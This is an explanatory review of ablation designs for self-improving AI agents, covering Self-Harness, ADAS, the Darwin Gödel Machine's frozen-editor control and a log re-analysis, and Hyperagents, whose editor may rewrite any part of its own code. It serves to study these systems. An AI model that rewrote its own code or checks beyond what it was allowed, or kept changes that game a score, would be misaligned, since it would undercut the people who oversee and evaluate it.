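# Ablation designs that separate self-generated gains from external help in self-improving agents

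## What a self-improving agent is and where its gains can come from

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes parts of its own software and keeps the changes that raise its score on a test. Most current examples are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task in many steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Researchers give such an agent a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, let it revise its own instructions, tools or code over many rounds, and report that the score went up. The reason for the increase is much less clear. A stronger model may have written the changes, human engineers may have supplied a good starting design, or the process may have used a lot of extra computation or kept a version that scored well by chance. To separate these causes, researchers use ablations,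 which rerun the process with one ingredient changed or removed.

### The solver, the harness and one turn of the loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness. In most of this work, the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed. The harness is everything around the model that people or programs can edit without changing the weights: prompts, tools, memory and control code. Many papers call it a scaffold. Editing the harness is worthwhile because the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. The agent that attempts the benchmark tasks is the solver, and the agent that writes changes to the harness is the editor (also "meta-agent", "evolver" or "improver"). The solver and editor may be the same program or separate programs, and may run on the same model or different ones.

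*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a typical loop. The system runs the solver on a set of tasks, saves the transcripts, and groups the failures by what the grader rejected and which behaviour led to it. The same model, acting as editor, reads a summary of those groups and proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one kind of failure. The system tests each edited harness on two sets of tasks and accepts an edit if the pass rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It merges the accepted edits and starts the next round from the merged harness. With the model MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench-2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the pass rate on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%.

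That second set is a selection set, because its scores help decide which edits are kept. Zhang and colleagues call it "held-out" because the editor never reads its transcripts, but a strictly held-out set contains only tasks that play no part in proposing or selecting edits. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also objects that a split the loop reuses during its search lacks the independence a final test needs.

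The edits can be modest. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) started with an agent that could change a file only by rewriting all of it. To fix one line in a thousand-line file, the model had to reproduce the other 999, which cost time and money. Early in the run, the agent wrote itself a tool that edits only a chosen range of lines. This added a tool to the harness but left the model unchanged. The tool could help the agent both solve benchmark tasks and revise its own code, since both involve editing files.

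### From the Gödel machine to the coding agents of 2025

Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much of a self-improving program's success is its own. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, recall Jürgen Schmidhuber's early criticism that systems of this kind relied heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed bad rules by hand. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical machine that needs no such user. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is more useful than leaving the code alone. Builders of language-model agents have no such proofs, so they test edits on benchmarks instead, as in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). In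 *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used a fixed editor that wrote new agents as code, scored them, and stored them in an archive that informed the next design. On a set of grid puzzles, the editor ran on GPT-4, while the agents it wrote ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Robeyns and colleagues built a similar loop in which the best agent so far becomes the next editor. They argued that ADAS was not self-improving, because its editor improves a different agent.

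### Three things that "it improved itself" can mean

That disagreement is partly about words, since people can use the phrase to make three separate claims. The authorship claim is that the model that solves the tasks also wrote the edits. The compounding claim is that the improved agent writes better edits than the original agent would have. The experience claim is that the edits draw on what happened when the agent ran, such as its failures, its transcripts and the scores of its earlier versions.

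Authors base their definitions on different claims. Robeyns and colleagues require the editor and the solver to be the same agent. Ren and colleagues require that signals from the agent's own runs drive the update. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also improve the mechanism producing the improvements, which is the compounding claim. Wei and colleagues use "self-evolution" for the process, whatever its outcome, and "self-improvement" only for a gain that a comparison has established.

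In practice, a system can meet one of these claims without showing that it meets another. *Self-Harness* meets the authorship claim by construction, and its editor works from the solver's own failures. But a rising pass rate measures the solver's performance, so it doesn't show whether the model proposes better edits under the tenth harness than under the first.

Gains may not compound even when the solver has clearly improved. Liu and colleagues discuss AIDE², in which a fixed editor repeatedly rewrote a research agent and kept the rewrites that passed. Its developers then used one of the resulting agents as the editor and compared it with the original editor from the same starting point. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two editors' results were about 0.780 and 0.782, which suggests that the improved research agent was no better at editing than the original editor.

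The most telling test of the experience claim comes from *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran an ADAS-style loop on four question-answering benchmarks and varied only what the editor could read. In the original arrangement, it read every earlier design with its scores. In a "parallel" version, it read only the seven starting agents, so each new design was a fresh attempt. In a third version, it read only the seven best designs so far. Averaged over the benchmarks and three runs, the best starting agent scored 49.0 on test questions, the original arrangement 52.2, the parallel version 55.9 and the third version 55.2. The loop therefore did better when the editor saw none of the designs the loop had produced than when it saw all of them. El and colleagues credit the third version with real learning, and it did score slightly higher than the parallel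 version on the questions used for selection, but it showed no advantage on the test questions.

Gains could also compound without experience. An agent with a better file-editing tool may write edits with fewer bugs even if it never sees any of its failures.

### Rival sources of a gain, and a control for each

Even if a system satisfies all three claims, most of its score might still come from something else. The table lists the main rival explanations and the experiment that tests each one.

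| Rival source of the gain | Control | What the experimenters do |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model writes the edits | Same-model control | Use one model as both editor and solver |
| The original agent would have written equally good edits | Frozen-editor control | Let the initial agent make every edit, so that improvements never reach the editor |
| People supplied the good ideas through seed agents, prompts and the choice of what is editable | Expert-designed equivalent | Compare with a harness that people built for the same tasks, ideally with recorded and comparable effort |
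| The evaluator's feedback makes no difference, and selection does the work | Random-edit baseline | Make edits without useful evidence, then select among them in the same way |
| The loop spends more computation | Matched budget | Give rival methods the same tokens, money, evaluations and feedback |
| The loop keeps lucky scores | No-op edits and a held-out set | Insert changes that should not affect behaviour and see how far the score moves; score the final harness on tasks that played no part in the loop |
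| The discovered parts are not what raised the score | Component knockout | Remove one discovered part of the final harness and measure the loss |

The harness can also call a stronger model, even if that model isn't the editor. Robeyns and colleagues' agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but could call a helper that ran on o3-mini, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. On two sets of hard mathematics and science questions, o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%, while the whole agent averaged 76%. In many of those runs, the main agent simply passed the problem to o3-mini. A same-model control therefore has to cover every model the harness calls.

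Human design is harder to subtract because there is so much of it. Hu and colleagues break a system like theirs into a search space (which agents the editor can express), a search algorithm and an evaluation function, and people choose all three. They also wrote a small framework that left the editor a single function to fill in, and they seeded the archive with five well-known hand-built designs, though they ran a version with an empty archive too. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) find in *Position* that most self-improvement across the field also runs inside a fixed loop that people designed.

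Some of the room for improvement can come from limits that people set. Robeyns and colleagues stopped their agent after five minutes per problem, which they concede may have made its starting scores lower than one would expect from the underlying model. They add that much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost. The self-improvement loop produced those fixes, but they compensated for a limit its designers had imposed. A fairer baseline would be a starting harness that experts have tuned under the same time limit.

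Evaluator feedback needs its own control because graders often return more than a score. Error messages and test results contain information that the test writers put there, and an editor may succeed by copying it into the harness. A random-edit baseline removes this information but keeps the selection step unchanged. If the score rises just as much, the feedback was not directing the edits. A smaller rise means that the feedback mattered, and that a rival method without access to it would be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

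The search uses computation, and so does every later use of the resulting agent. One of the designs that the ADAS editor discovered early has the model reason through a question several times, refine the answers and combine the best of them. This may well be a good design, but it also uses more model calls per question. El and colleagues found that the agents their loop designed cost more to run than the starting agents. Measured by cost per correct answer, the best parallel design recovered its design cost only after about 15,000 questions on two of the four benchmarks, and never did on the other two. Liu and colleagues point out that two editors that test the same number of candidates can still use different amounts of computation to write and check them, so matching the number of candidates is not enough to match budgets.

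Measured gains can also come from chance. Robeyns and colleagues reported a rise from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A rise that large is unlikely to be all noise, but 53% was the highest of sixteen scores, and the last four versions in the run scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. Some of these swings may reflect good and bad edits, and some may be chance; one evaluation per version is not enough to distinguish them. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much results can vary when nothing has changed. They study training of a model's weights, not harness edits, but the method applies to both. They evaluated an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem, and it appeared to learn 6 problems and lose 9. A loop that compares versions using scores this unstable will sometimes keep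 an edit that did nothing.

### What a single contrast can and cannot show

An ablation compares two runs that differ in one thing. Suppose an agent scores 40 at the start and 52 after the full loop. The experimenters then repeat the loop with the same starting agent, tasks and budget, but have the original agent make every edit. This frozen-editor run ends at 48. The 4-point difference estimates how much the loop gained by letting improved agents do the editing. The other 8 points arose without any compounding, and they can't be divided among the model's own good ideas, human design, computation and luck using this comparison.

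The start-to-end gain of 12 doesn't identify a cause, because too much changed between the two scores. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) lists four processes that would each produce the same rising curve: edits that repair the particular failure the editor saw, edits that help regardless of that failure, selection that keeps variants that happen to work, and an editor that produces working variants more often.

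The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a real experiment with the same design as the invented one. MetaRSI-v1, a system that can also revise its own improvement policies, continued from the same starting point with and without an update to its improver. In the next round, it gained 7.2 points with the update and 4.9 without it. Over five rounds, the gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points. The update seems to have helped, but about four-fifths of the cumulative gain appeared without it. The comparison counts the resources used to update the improver separately, so the budgets match only for the work after the update.

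It is tempting to run several ablations and split the total gain among them like a bill. This generally fails. Suppose the experimenters in the invented case also withhold useful evidence from the editor, once with improved agents editing and once with the original:

| | Useful evidence | No useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improved agents edit | 52 | 46 |
| Original agent edits | 48 | 45 |

Without improved editing, the full loop scores 4 points lower, and without evidence it scores 6 lower. With neither, the loop still gains 5 points over the starting score of 40. These contributions add up to 15, but the whole gain is only 12. The extra 3 points are the interaction between the two ingredients, 52 − 48 − 46 + 45 = 3. In this example, a better editor makes better use of evidence, so both contrasts count the same 3 points. Contrasts can also add up to less than the whole gain. If an agent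 has written itself two tools that do the same job, removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged. Those two results would suggest that neither tool mattered, even though removing both might undo the whole gain.

These comparisons assume that a loop's final score is stable, but it often varies between runs. Robeyns and colleagues saw their agent's first ideas shape its later ones, so a run that began with a poor suggestion tended to keep producing variations on it. For that reason alone, two runs of the same loop can end with different scores. A 4-point difference between one full run and one frozen-editor run may therefore reflect only a better first idea, and experimenters have to repeat both versions several times before they can credit the difference to the editor.

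## The Darwin Gödel Machine: freezing the editor and re-reading the logs

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In 2025 its developers ran a frozen-editor control and released the logs of all their runs. The full system raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%, while the best agent from the frozen-editor run scored 39%. The developers concluded that self-improvement was essential to the result. In October 2026, Rong He re-read the logs and found no sign that the edits targeted the failures that had prompted them, although self-editing did change how often an edit produced an agent that still worked.

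### How one iteration works

The DGM starts with one deliberately simple agent. It runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running shell commands and one that can show a file or overwrite it completely. From there, the system builds up an archive of agents over 80 iterations. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
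2. It picks a problem for the parent, usually a benchmark task that the parent failed.
3. o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reads the log of that failure and writes a proposal for improving the agent.
4. The parent implements the proposal in a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
5. The system tests the child on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The rule for picking parents is precise. A parent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children gets the weight

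w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With no children, an agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5 and one that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the system is about ten times as likely to pick the better one. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about level. A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Scores matter because they decide which agents get more children, and because the developers report the best agent at the end.

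In the third step, o1 gets the agent's code, the log of its attempt, the code change it submitted, the private tests that grade the task, and the results of those tests. The prompt asks for one improvement that isn't specific to the task or its repository, and o1 phrases it like a feature request. The coding agent then works from this request without seeing the failure itself.

Testing takes a lot of compute, so it happens in stages. Each child first tries 10 tasks, and those that pass try 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive tries another 140. The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in six languages. A child must solve more than 40% of the first 10 Polyglot tasks to go on to the next 50.

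Some of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent were simple tool improvements. The original tool rewrote the whole file, while the improved tools let the agent view a range of lines and replace one exact piece of text. Another edit made the agent check its solution and start again, up to three times, if it had changed nothing or only test files. Later agents generated several solutions and used another model call to choose among them. These last changes raise the score partly by using more computation on each task.

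### What the frozen editor isolates

The developers compared the full system with three variants:

| Version | How it differs | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | No edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Frozen editor | The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The system always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
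| No archive | The system always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With the editor frozen, the system still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so around three-fifths of the improvement came without any improved agent doing the editing. Sakana AI helped build the system, and its public announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes this control as "far worse" and presents the result as evidence that self-modification "speeds up its own learning". Changing only the rule for picking parents, as in the greedy version, reduced the gain almost as much as freezing the editor did.

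The DGM's 30-point gain also depended on its weak initial agent, which the developers chose so that improvement would be easy to see. OpenHands, a human-built open-source agent, solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. Much of the DGM's gain was therefore catching up with what engineers already knew how to build, although it did so without copying their code.

In the developers' pseudocode, the full run and the frozen-editor run differ only in which agent makes the edit. In both runs, o1 reads each failure and decides what to build, the developers' prompts guide it, and the same rule picks parents from an archive. Comparing the runs therefore can't show how much any of these contributed.

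The developers had o1 diagnose the agent's failures because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available, though they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing its own failures. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the edits and a third model, o3-mini, solves the tasks. So neither benchmark has a same-model control, and the claim that the agent writes its own edits holds only on SWE-bench and only for the step that turns a proposal into code.

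The prompts also give o1 a good deal of engineering advice: tools should work in any repository, the agent will recognise common tools by itself but may need instructions for unusual ones, and endless loops can leave it stuck. For Polyglot, the developers added a note on how to write tool definitions, with examples of arguments that the format doesn't permit. A badly formed definition can stop an agent from working, so this note probably raised the share of working agents with either kind of editor.

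The improved editors and the initial editor also never work on the same code, because the two archives contain different agents after the first few iterations. The AIDE² test avoided this problem by starting both editors from the same point, a design that *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calls a same-start comparison. The Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2024 system that rewrites its own improvement program, was tested in a similar way. Its rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A single frozen-editor run would not reveal this dependence on the model.

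The runs had the same number of iterations, but the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and each baseline about $10,000. Part of the difference arose because only working agents get a full evaluation, and by the developers' percentages the full run produced about 41 of them, against 26 with the frozen editor. At $350 for each 60-task evaluation, the 15 extra agents account for about $5,000. Strong agents also went through longer evaluations and cost more to run. The extra working agents also gave the full DGM more candidates from which to pick its best score.

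Chance is harder to assess because each benchmark has only one frozen-editor run, which can't show how much the results vary. The developers ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the frozen-editor score of 28% is far below that range. But on 50 tasks, 38% against 28% means 19 solved tasks against 14, and each figure is the best score in its archive. When the developers tested the best DGM agent on all of Polyglot, it scored 30.7%, while the starting agent stayed at about 14%.

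The remaining gain isn't just luck on the selection set. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, although Polyglot had played no part in its development. It also improved when the developers swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks against the starting agent's 19.0%. Transfer from the Polyglot run was weaker. Its best agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the starting agent's 20.0%. When either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, it scored barely one point above the starting agent on Polyglot.

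None of this shows that the better agents were better editors. The developers assume they are because editing an agent is itself a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by running the DGM with newer models and comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. Even these weak correlations may overstate the agents' editing skill, since a child inherits most of its parent's code. In the original SWE-bench logs, a parent that scored 10 points higher had children that scored about 6.5 points higher, and inheritance alone could produce that pattern.

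### Did the edits repair the failures behind them?

The frozen-editor contrast compares whole runs. Rong He looked at single edits. For each one, the logs record which failed task o1 read about, and how the child later did on that task and on the parent's other failures. If the failure shaped the edit in a way that mattered for that failure, the child should repair it more often than it repairs the others. Rong He calls this directedness. For one edit, let e be the target, meaning the failed task that o1 saw, and let Y(t) be 1 if the child solves task t and 0 if it doesn't. Then

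d = Y(e) − (the average of Y(t) over the parent's other failures),

and directedness is the average of d over all edits.

The DGM draws each target at random from the parent's failures, which makes the comparison interpretable even though some tasks are easier to repair, some children are better, and scores are noisy. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If the choice of target had no influence on the child, the target is equally likely to be any of the 40 tasks, so there is a 10% chance that it is one of the 4 the child repaired, however hard the tasks are and however good the child is. The sum of these chances over all edits is the expected number of repaired targets if the edits have no directedness.

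Later parents depend on how earlier edits turned out, so the edits aren't independent, and many standard tests don't strictly apply. But every draw uses fresh randomness, so the calculation remains correct for each edit given everything that came before it. The re-analysis turns this into a test that works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets part of it that the child will repair its target. Each bet multiplies the money by

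1 + λ(y − q),

where y is 1 if the child repaired its target and 0 if not, q is the share of the parent's failures that the child repaired, and λ sets the size of the bet. (The actual test averages over 20 values of λ.) Without directedness, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the series runs. Reaching $20 would therefore count as evidence of directedness at the usual 5% level, with no need for approximations that hold only in large samples.

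The gambler ended with 15 cents. Of 145 edits with a usable result, 12 repaired their target, and 16.4 would have done so by chance. In percentages, the children repaired 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of the parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points. No single run showed a significant effect:

| Run | Edits | Targets repaired | Expected without directedness |
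|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full DGM | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, frozen editor | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, full DGM | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, frozen editor | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |

With so few repairs, the test might have had too little data to detect an effect. To estimate this, Rong He added an artificial boost to the targets' repair rate and checked how often a simpler version of the test detected it. The detection rate was 72% for a boost of 6 points, 89% for 8 points and 96% for 10 points. A 10-point boost would roughly double the repair rate, so the test would almost certainly have detected an effect that strong, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points.

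Edits might also target something broader than the single task. For example, a failure on a Rust exercise could lead to an edit that helps with Rust in general. The logs show no detectable effect of this kind for programming languages on Polyglot or for code repositories on SWE-bench.

The text of the proposals is consistent with this. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 suggested letting the agent edit a range of lines in response to each of three different failures from two repositories. By a measure of text similarity, a proposal was closer to the failure it targeted than to another of the parent's failures only 58% of the time, where chance would be 50%. o1 often seems to have suggested what a sensible engineer would add to such a basic agent, regardless of the failure.

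The failures may still have been useful as feedback. If one missing tool causes every failure, an edit that adds it will help with all of them equally, and directedness will be zero even though the diagnosis was correct. The DGM's prompt asks for this kind of general improvement. Rong He argues that an edit that removes the cause of one failure should still repair that failure more often than a randomly chosen other one, unless all the failures share that cause. This seems right, but it applies only if the edit does remove the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been unable to solve many of the tasks with any harness, and then even an accurate diagnosis would not have led to a repair. The measure can detect directedness, as it did in one of He's controlled experiments, in which a small model saw the failed question along with its answer.

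The logs also allow a limited check on one human contribution. On SWE-bench, the system chose at random between giving the agent a failed task and giving it a goal that the developers had written, such as "solve empty patches" for agents that often submitted no code. Among the children that worked and completed at least 50 tasks, every one given the empty-patches goal submitted fewer empty solutions than its parent. The average drop was 10.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for other edits. Counting all attempts, including those that produced broken agents, the evidence that the goal helped is weak. Edits that followed human-written goals raised the overall score by an average of 0.34 points, about the same as edits based on o1's diagnoses (0.33 points).

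### A simulated run in which edits don't help on average

The best score rose by 30 points, even though a typical edit barely changed the score. In the full SWE-bench run, children scored 1.1 points higher than their parents on average. They scored 0.7 points lower with the frozen editor and 0.1 points higher without the archive. Individual changes vary so widely that none of these averages is clearly different from zero. A typical edit in the full run fixed about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6 others.

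The no-archive run does not select on score, so every working child replaces its parent, even if it scores lower. The run started at 20%, and its highest score in 80 iterations was 23.3%. If the average edit had added more than about half a percentage point, the score would probably have climbed higher.

He then simulated all three SWE-bench runs on the assumption that edits are as likely to hurt as to help. Each simulated edit changes the agent's true score by a random amount with an average of zero. The typical size of the change comes from the logs: a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the full DGM and 6.1 points for the frozen editor. The simulation also uses the measured share of edits that produce a working agent, adds 2.3 points of noise to each score, and follows the DGM's own rules for picking parents and filling the archive. After 2,000 repetitions of each run, the best scores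 looked like this:

| SWE-bench run | Median simulated best score | Middle 90% of simulations | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Frozen editor | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 | 0.39 |
| No archive | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 | 0.23 |

Scores rise in the simulation because selection works on inherited differences. An edit that adds 6 points is as common as one that removes 6, but an agent that got the helpful edit is more likely to become a parent. Its children inherit the improvement, and the next helpful edit adds to it. Agents with harmful edits stay in the archive but have few children, so scores rise without anyone having to know in advance which edits will work. The gains are mostly real, since the noise in each measurement is much smaller than the differences between edits.

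The simulation shows that this process could have produced the observed scores, not that it did. The sizes of the edits and the share of working agents come from the same runs that the simulation reproduces, so the match isn't an independent prediction. The ranges are also so wide that the full DGM could have finished anywhere between 37% and 65% and still agreed with the model. The measured average change of +1.1 points per edit has an uncertainty of about the same size, so the edits may help a little on average or not at all. Small average gains could add up over a long lineage.

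The simulation's match to the no-archive run is the weakest evidence. For that run, it sets the real effect of every edit to zero and treats all the variation in the log as measurement noise. With noisy measurements, an agent that starts at 20% and never changes will have a best score slightly above 20%. It is also a little odd to assume that edits have no effect in this run but effects of 6 points in the others, when the same models wrote all of them.

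The simulated edits in this analysis are also just numbers, not random edits to a real agent, and their spread comes from edits that capable models wrote after reading about failures. Truly random changes to a program would nearly always break it. The editor is therefore essential even if selection accounts for the rest of the gains, because it supplies changes that run and are sometimes very good. It is still unknown whether the editor needs the failure logs to do this.

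A real random-edit baseline would keep the DGM's archive, tests and parent selection, but give the coding agent proposals that o1 wrote without seeing any failure, or after seeing a failure from an unrelated agent. A 60-task evaluation on Polyglot cost the developers about $5, so testing 80 agents would cost at most about $400, plus the cost of writing the edits. If the best score still rose to about 38%, the failure logs would have contributed little.

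### Working agents, and whether they count as self-improvement

The clearest difference between self-editing and the frozen editor is in the share of attempts that yield a working agent, which Rong He calls viability. On SWE-bench it was 49% when agents edited themselves and 33% when the initial agent made the edits. On Polyglot it was 75% against 23%. (The developers' own SWE-bench figures, 51.3% and 32.5%, are nearly the same.)

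In the first half of the SWE-bench runs, the two kinds of editor did about equally well, at 43% and 42%. In the second half, self-editing rose to 55% and the frozen editor fell to 23%. Across both benchmarks, the frozen editor did worse when it edited better agents. In the fitted model, each additional 10 points of parent score reduced the frozen editor's odds of producing a working child by about 60%, while self-editing showed no such decline.

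The file-editing tool is one plausible reason. The initial agent overwrites whole files, which probably becomes riskier as its descendants' code grows longer, while later agents can replace a single passage. The logs don't isolate this cause, though, and the initial agent could also edit files through shell commands.

Viability could explain much of the difference in scores. In the simulation, edits in the full DGM are no better on average than those with the frozen editor, and their spread is nearly the same. But the median best score is 51% for the full DGM and 44% with the frozen editor, mainly because the full DGM has more working agents to select from. The ranges of best scores overlap so much that an 11-point gap between single runs would not be unusual. The real repeats on Polyglot varied much less than these simulated SWE-bench runs, so the simulation may exaggerate the role of chance,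 but three repeats on a different benchmark are not enough to establish that.

Whether a higher share of working agents counts as self-improvement under the compounding claim depends on what "better edits" means. If an edit is better when it is more likely to run, the later agents seem to be better editors than the original. This skill matters because a programmer whose changes work twice as often gets more done, even if the ideas behind them are no better. The improvement also came from the loop, since the later agents differ from the initial one only in code that the loop produced.

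Judged by score gains, the evidence suggests that better agents do not make better edits. In the full SWE-bench run, higher-scoring parents did not make edits with larger gains, and the average gain fell as the run went on. But the design made any other result unlikely, because o1 decides what to build in every run and o1 never improves. A better coding agent can implement a proposal more reliably, but it doesn't choose which improvement to attempt. Self-editing was therefore most likely to affect viability, and a system whose agents diagnosed themselves might behave differently.

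The benefit is also limited. Because 43% of agents already worked at the start, even perfect reliability would give only about 2.3 times as many working candidates per attempt. In the second half of the SWE-bench runs, more of the gap came from the frozen editor's decline than from the self-editor's improvement. Self-editing partly made the agents more reliable and partly just let them keep up with their own changing code. An experiment could separate these two effects by giving the initial agent and a late agent the same parents and proposals, then counting how many working children each produces.

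### How far these findings reach

All of this evidence comes from one system, in which o1 wrote the proposals and Claude 3.5 Sonnet implemented them, in runs of 80 iterations. Both models are now old, and a stronger editor might make more targeted changes. Some of the data are also sparse. The full SWE-bench run supplies only 23 of the 145 edits in the directedness test, the developers evaluated each agent once, and most Polyglot children tried only 10 tasks. The log of the no-archive run on Polyglot covers just 20 attempts. Later frozen-editor experiments with other systems and newer models can test whether the pattern holds.

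The result on directedness is especially hard to generalise, because the DGM's prompt is for improvements that aren't specific to the failure, and the coding agent never sees it. A loop like *Self-Harness*, which targets one kind of failure with each edit, might well produce directed edits. Its developers could check this in the same way by drawing the failures at random and recording how each edited harness did on all the other failures.

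## Hyperagents and SelfSearch: freezing the improver in newer systems

The frozen-editor control on the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tested a limited kind of self-improvement, because later agents could carry out proposals more reliably but an unchanging model, o1, decided what to build. Two systems from 2026, Hyperagents and SelfSearch, let the agent choose its own changes. Both papers repeated the frozen-editor control, and in both the full system scored higher on average than the version with a frozen editor. In Hyperagents, freezing the editor removed half of the gain on one task and all of it on another. In SelfSearch, the difference was two to four tasks out of 120.

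### How Hyperagents makes the editor editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the solver and the editor into one program and lets the editor rewrite any part of it, including itself. The system, DGM-H, keeps the DGM's archive and a similar rule for picking parents, but drops the separate diagnosis step and its human-written prompts.

The starting program is deliberately simple. The solver makes a single model call. The editor has a shell, a file-editing tool, and access to earlier results and the number of iterations left. Its instruction is one sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. The tests, task data, models, number of iterations and rule for picking parents stay outside the editable program.

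Over a run, the editors built themselves editing tools: a file that tracks every generation's scores, a memory of notes on which changes had helped and why, and a check for solvers that give nearly the same verdict every time. In one case, the check flagged a paper reviewer that accepted 99% of papers and got 49% of its decisions right. After the correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

### The controls and their scores

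The main experiment covers two tasks at once. In paper review, the solver reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, it writes a function that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements, and a training program uses that function to train the robot. The loop uses walking forward as the training task, and the held-out test is to raise the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations, with 95% intervals.

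| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

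The initial solver scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format. A correctly formatted solver that accepted every paper would be right about half the time, so much of the 71-point gain comes from fixing the format. The frozen editor usually failed to make even that fix in 100 iterations, perhaps because its one-sentence instruction gives it no goal.

An agent had to pass a short first test on both tasks before it was fully evaluated on both. Solvers that could not answer in the right format on paper review may therefore also have limited the frozen-editor run's progress on reward design.

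Zhang and colleagues report that the full system significantly beat the frozen editor on both tasks (p < 0.05). An exact two-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs of runs, so this result depends on a one-sided or approximate version. The gaps are still large compared with the intervals. The comparison holds the number of iterations constant but not the amount of computation, because an evolved editor may make more model calls per iteration, up to a time limit.

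Only reward design has a same-model control, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote both the edits and the reward functions. In paper review, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the edits but GPT-4o reviewed the papers. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, DGM-H rose from 14% to 34% (interval 30–38%) on the training tasks. This is close to the DGM's 38%, although DGM-H lacks the DGM's human-written diagnosis step. The frozen-editor comparison does not cover coding.

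### How much a rewritten prompt achieved

The original DGM failed on these tasks largely because its diagnosis prompt is about coding. The developers rewrote this prompt for the customised version. They included the code of both the editor and the solver, a task description, a score report and a log, and asked for an improvement to either agent. Much of the remaining wording is identical.

With the new prompt, the median score rose from zero to 0.590 on paper review and from zero to 0.348 on reward design. Measured from the initial agent, the gains are 83% of DGM-H's on paper review and 92% on reward design, and the remaining differences are not statistically significant. A fairly small amount of human engineering could therefore replace most of the gain from the editable editor.

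The comparison did not match effort on the two sides. The developers publish both prompts but no record of the hours or drafts that went into the new one, while a 100-iteration DGM-H run uses about 33 million tokens on editing alone. The customised system is also only partly a human product, because its coding agent kept improving itself during the run.

The human-built solutions are weak baselines too. The paper reviewer came from a project that uses it to improve AI-written papers, and its prompt tells it to reject a paper when unsure. The reward function rewards height, which teaches the robot to stand tall, although jumping would get it higher. DGM-H almost always found reward functions that produced jumping, while the customised DGM often got stuck on ones that produced standing.

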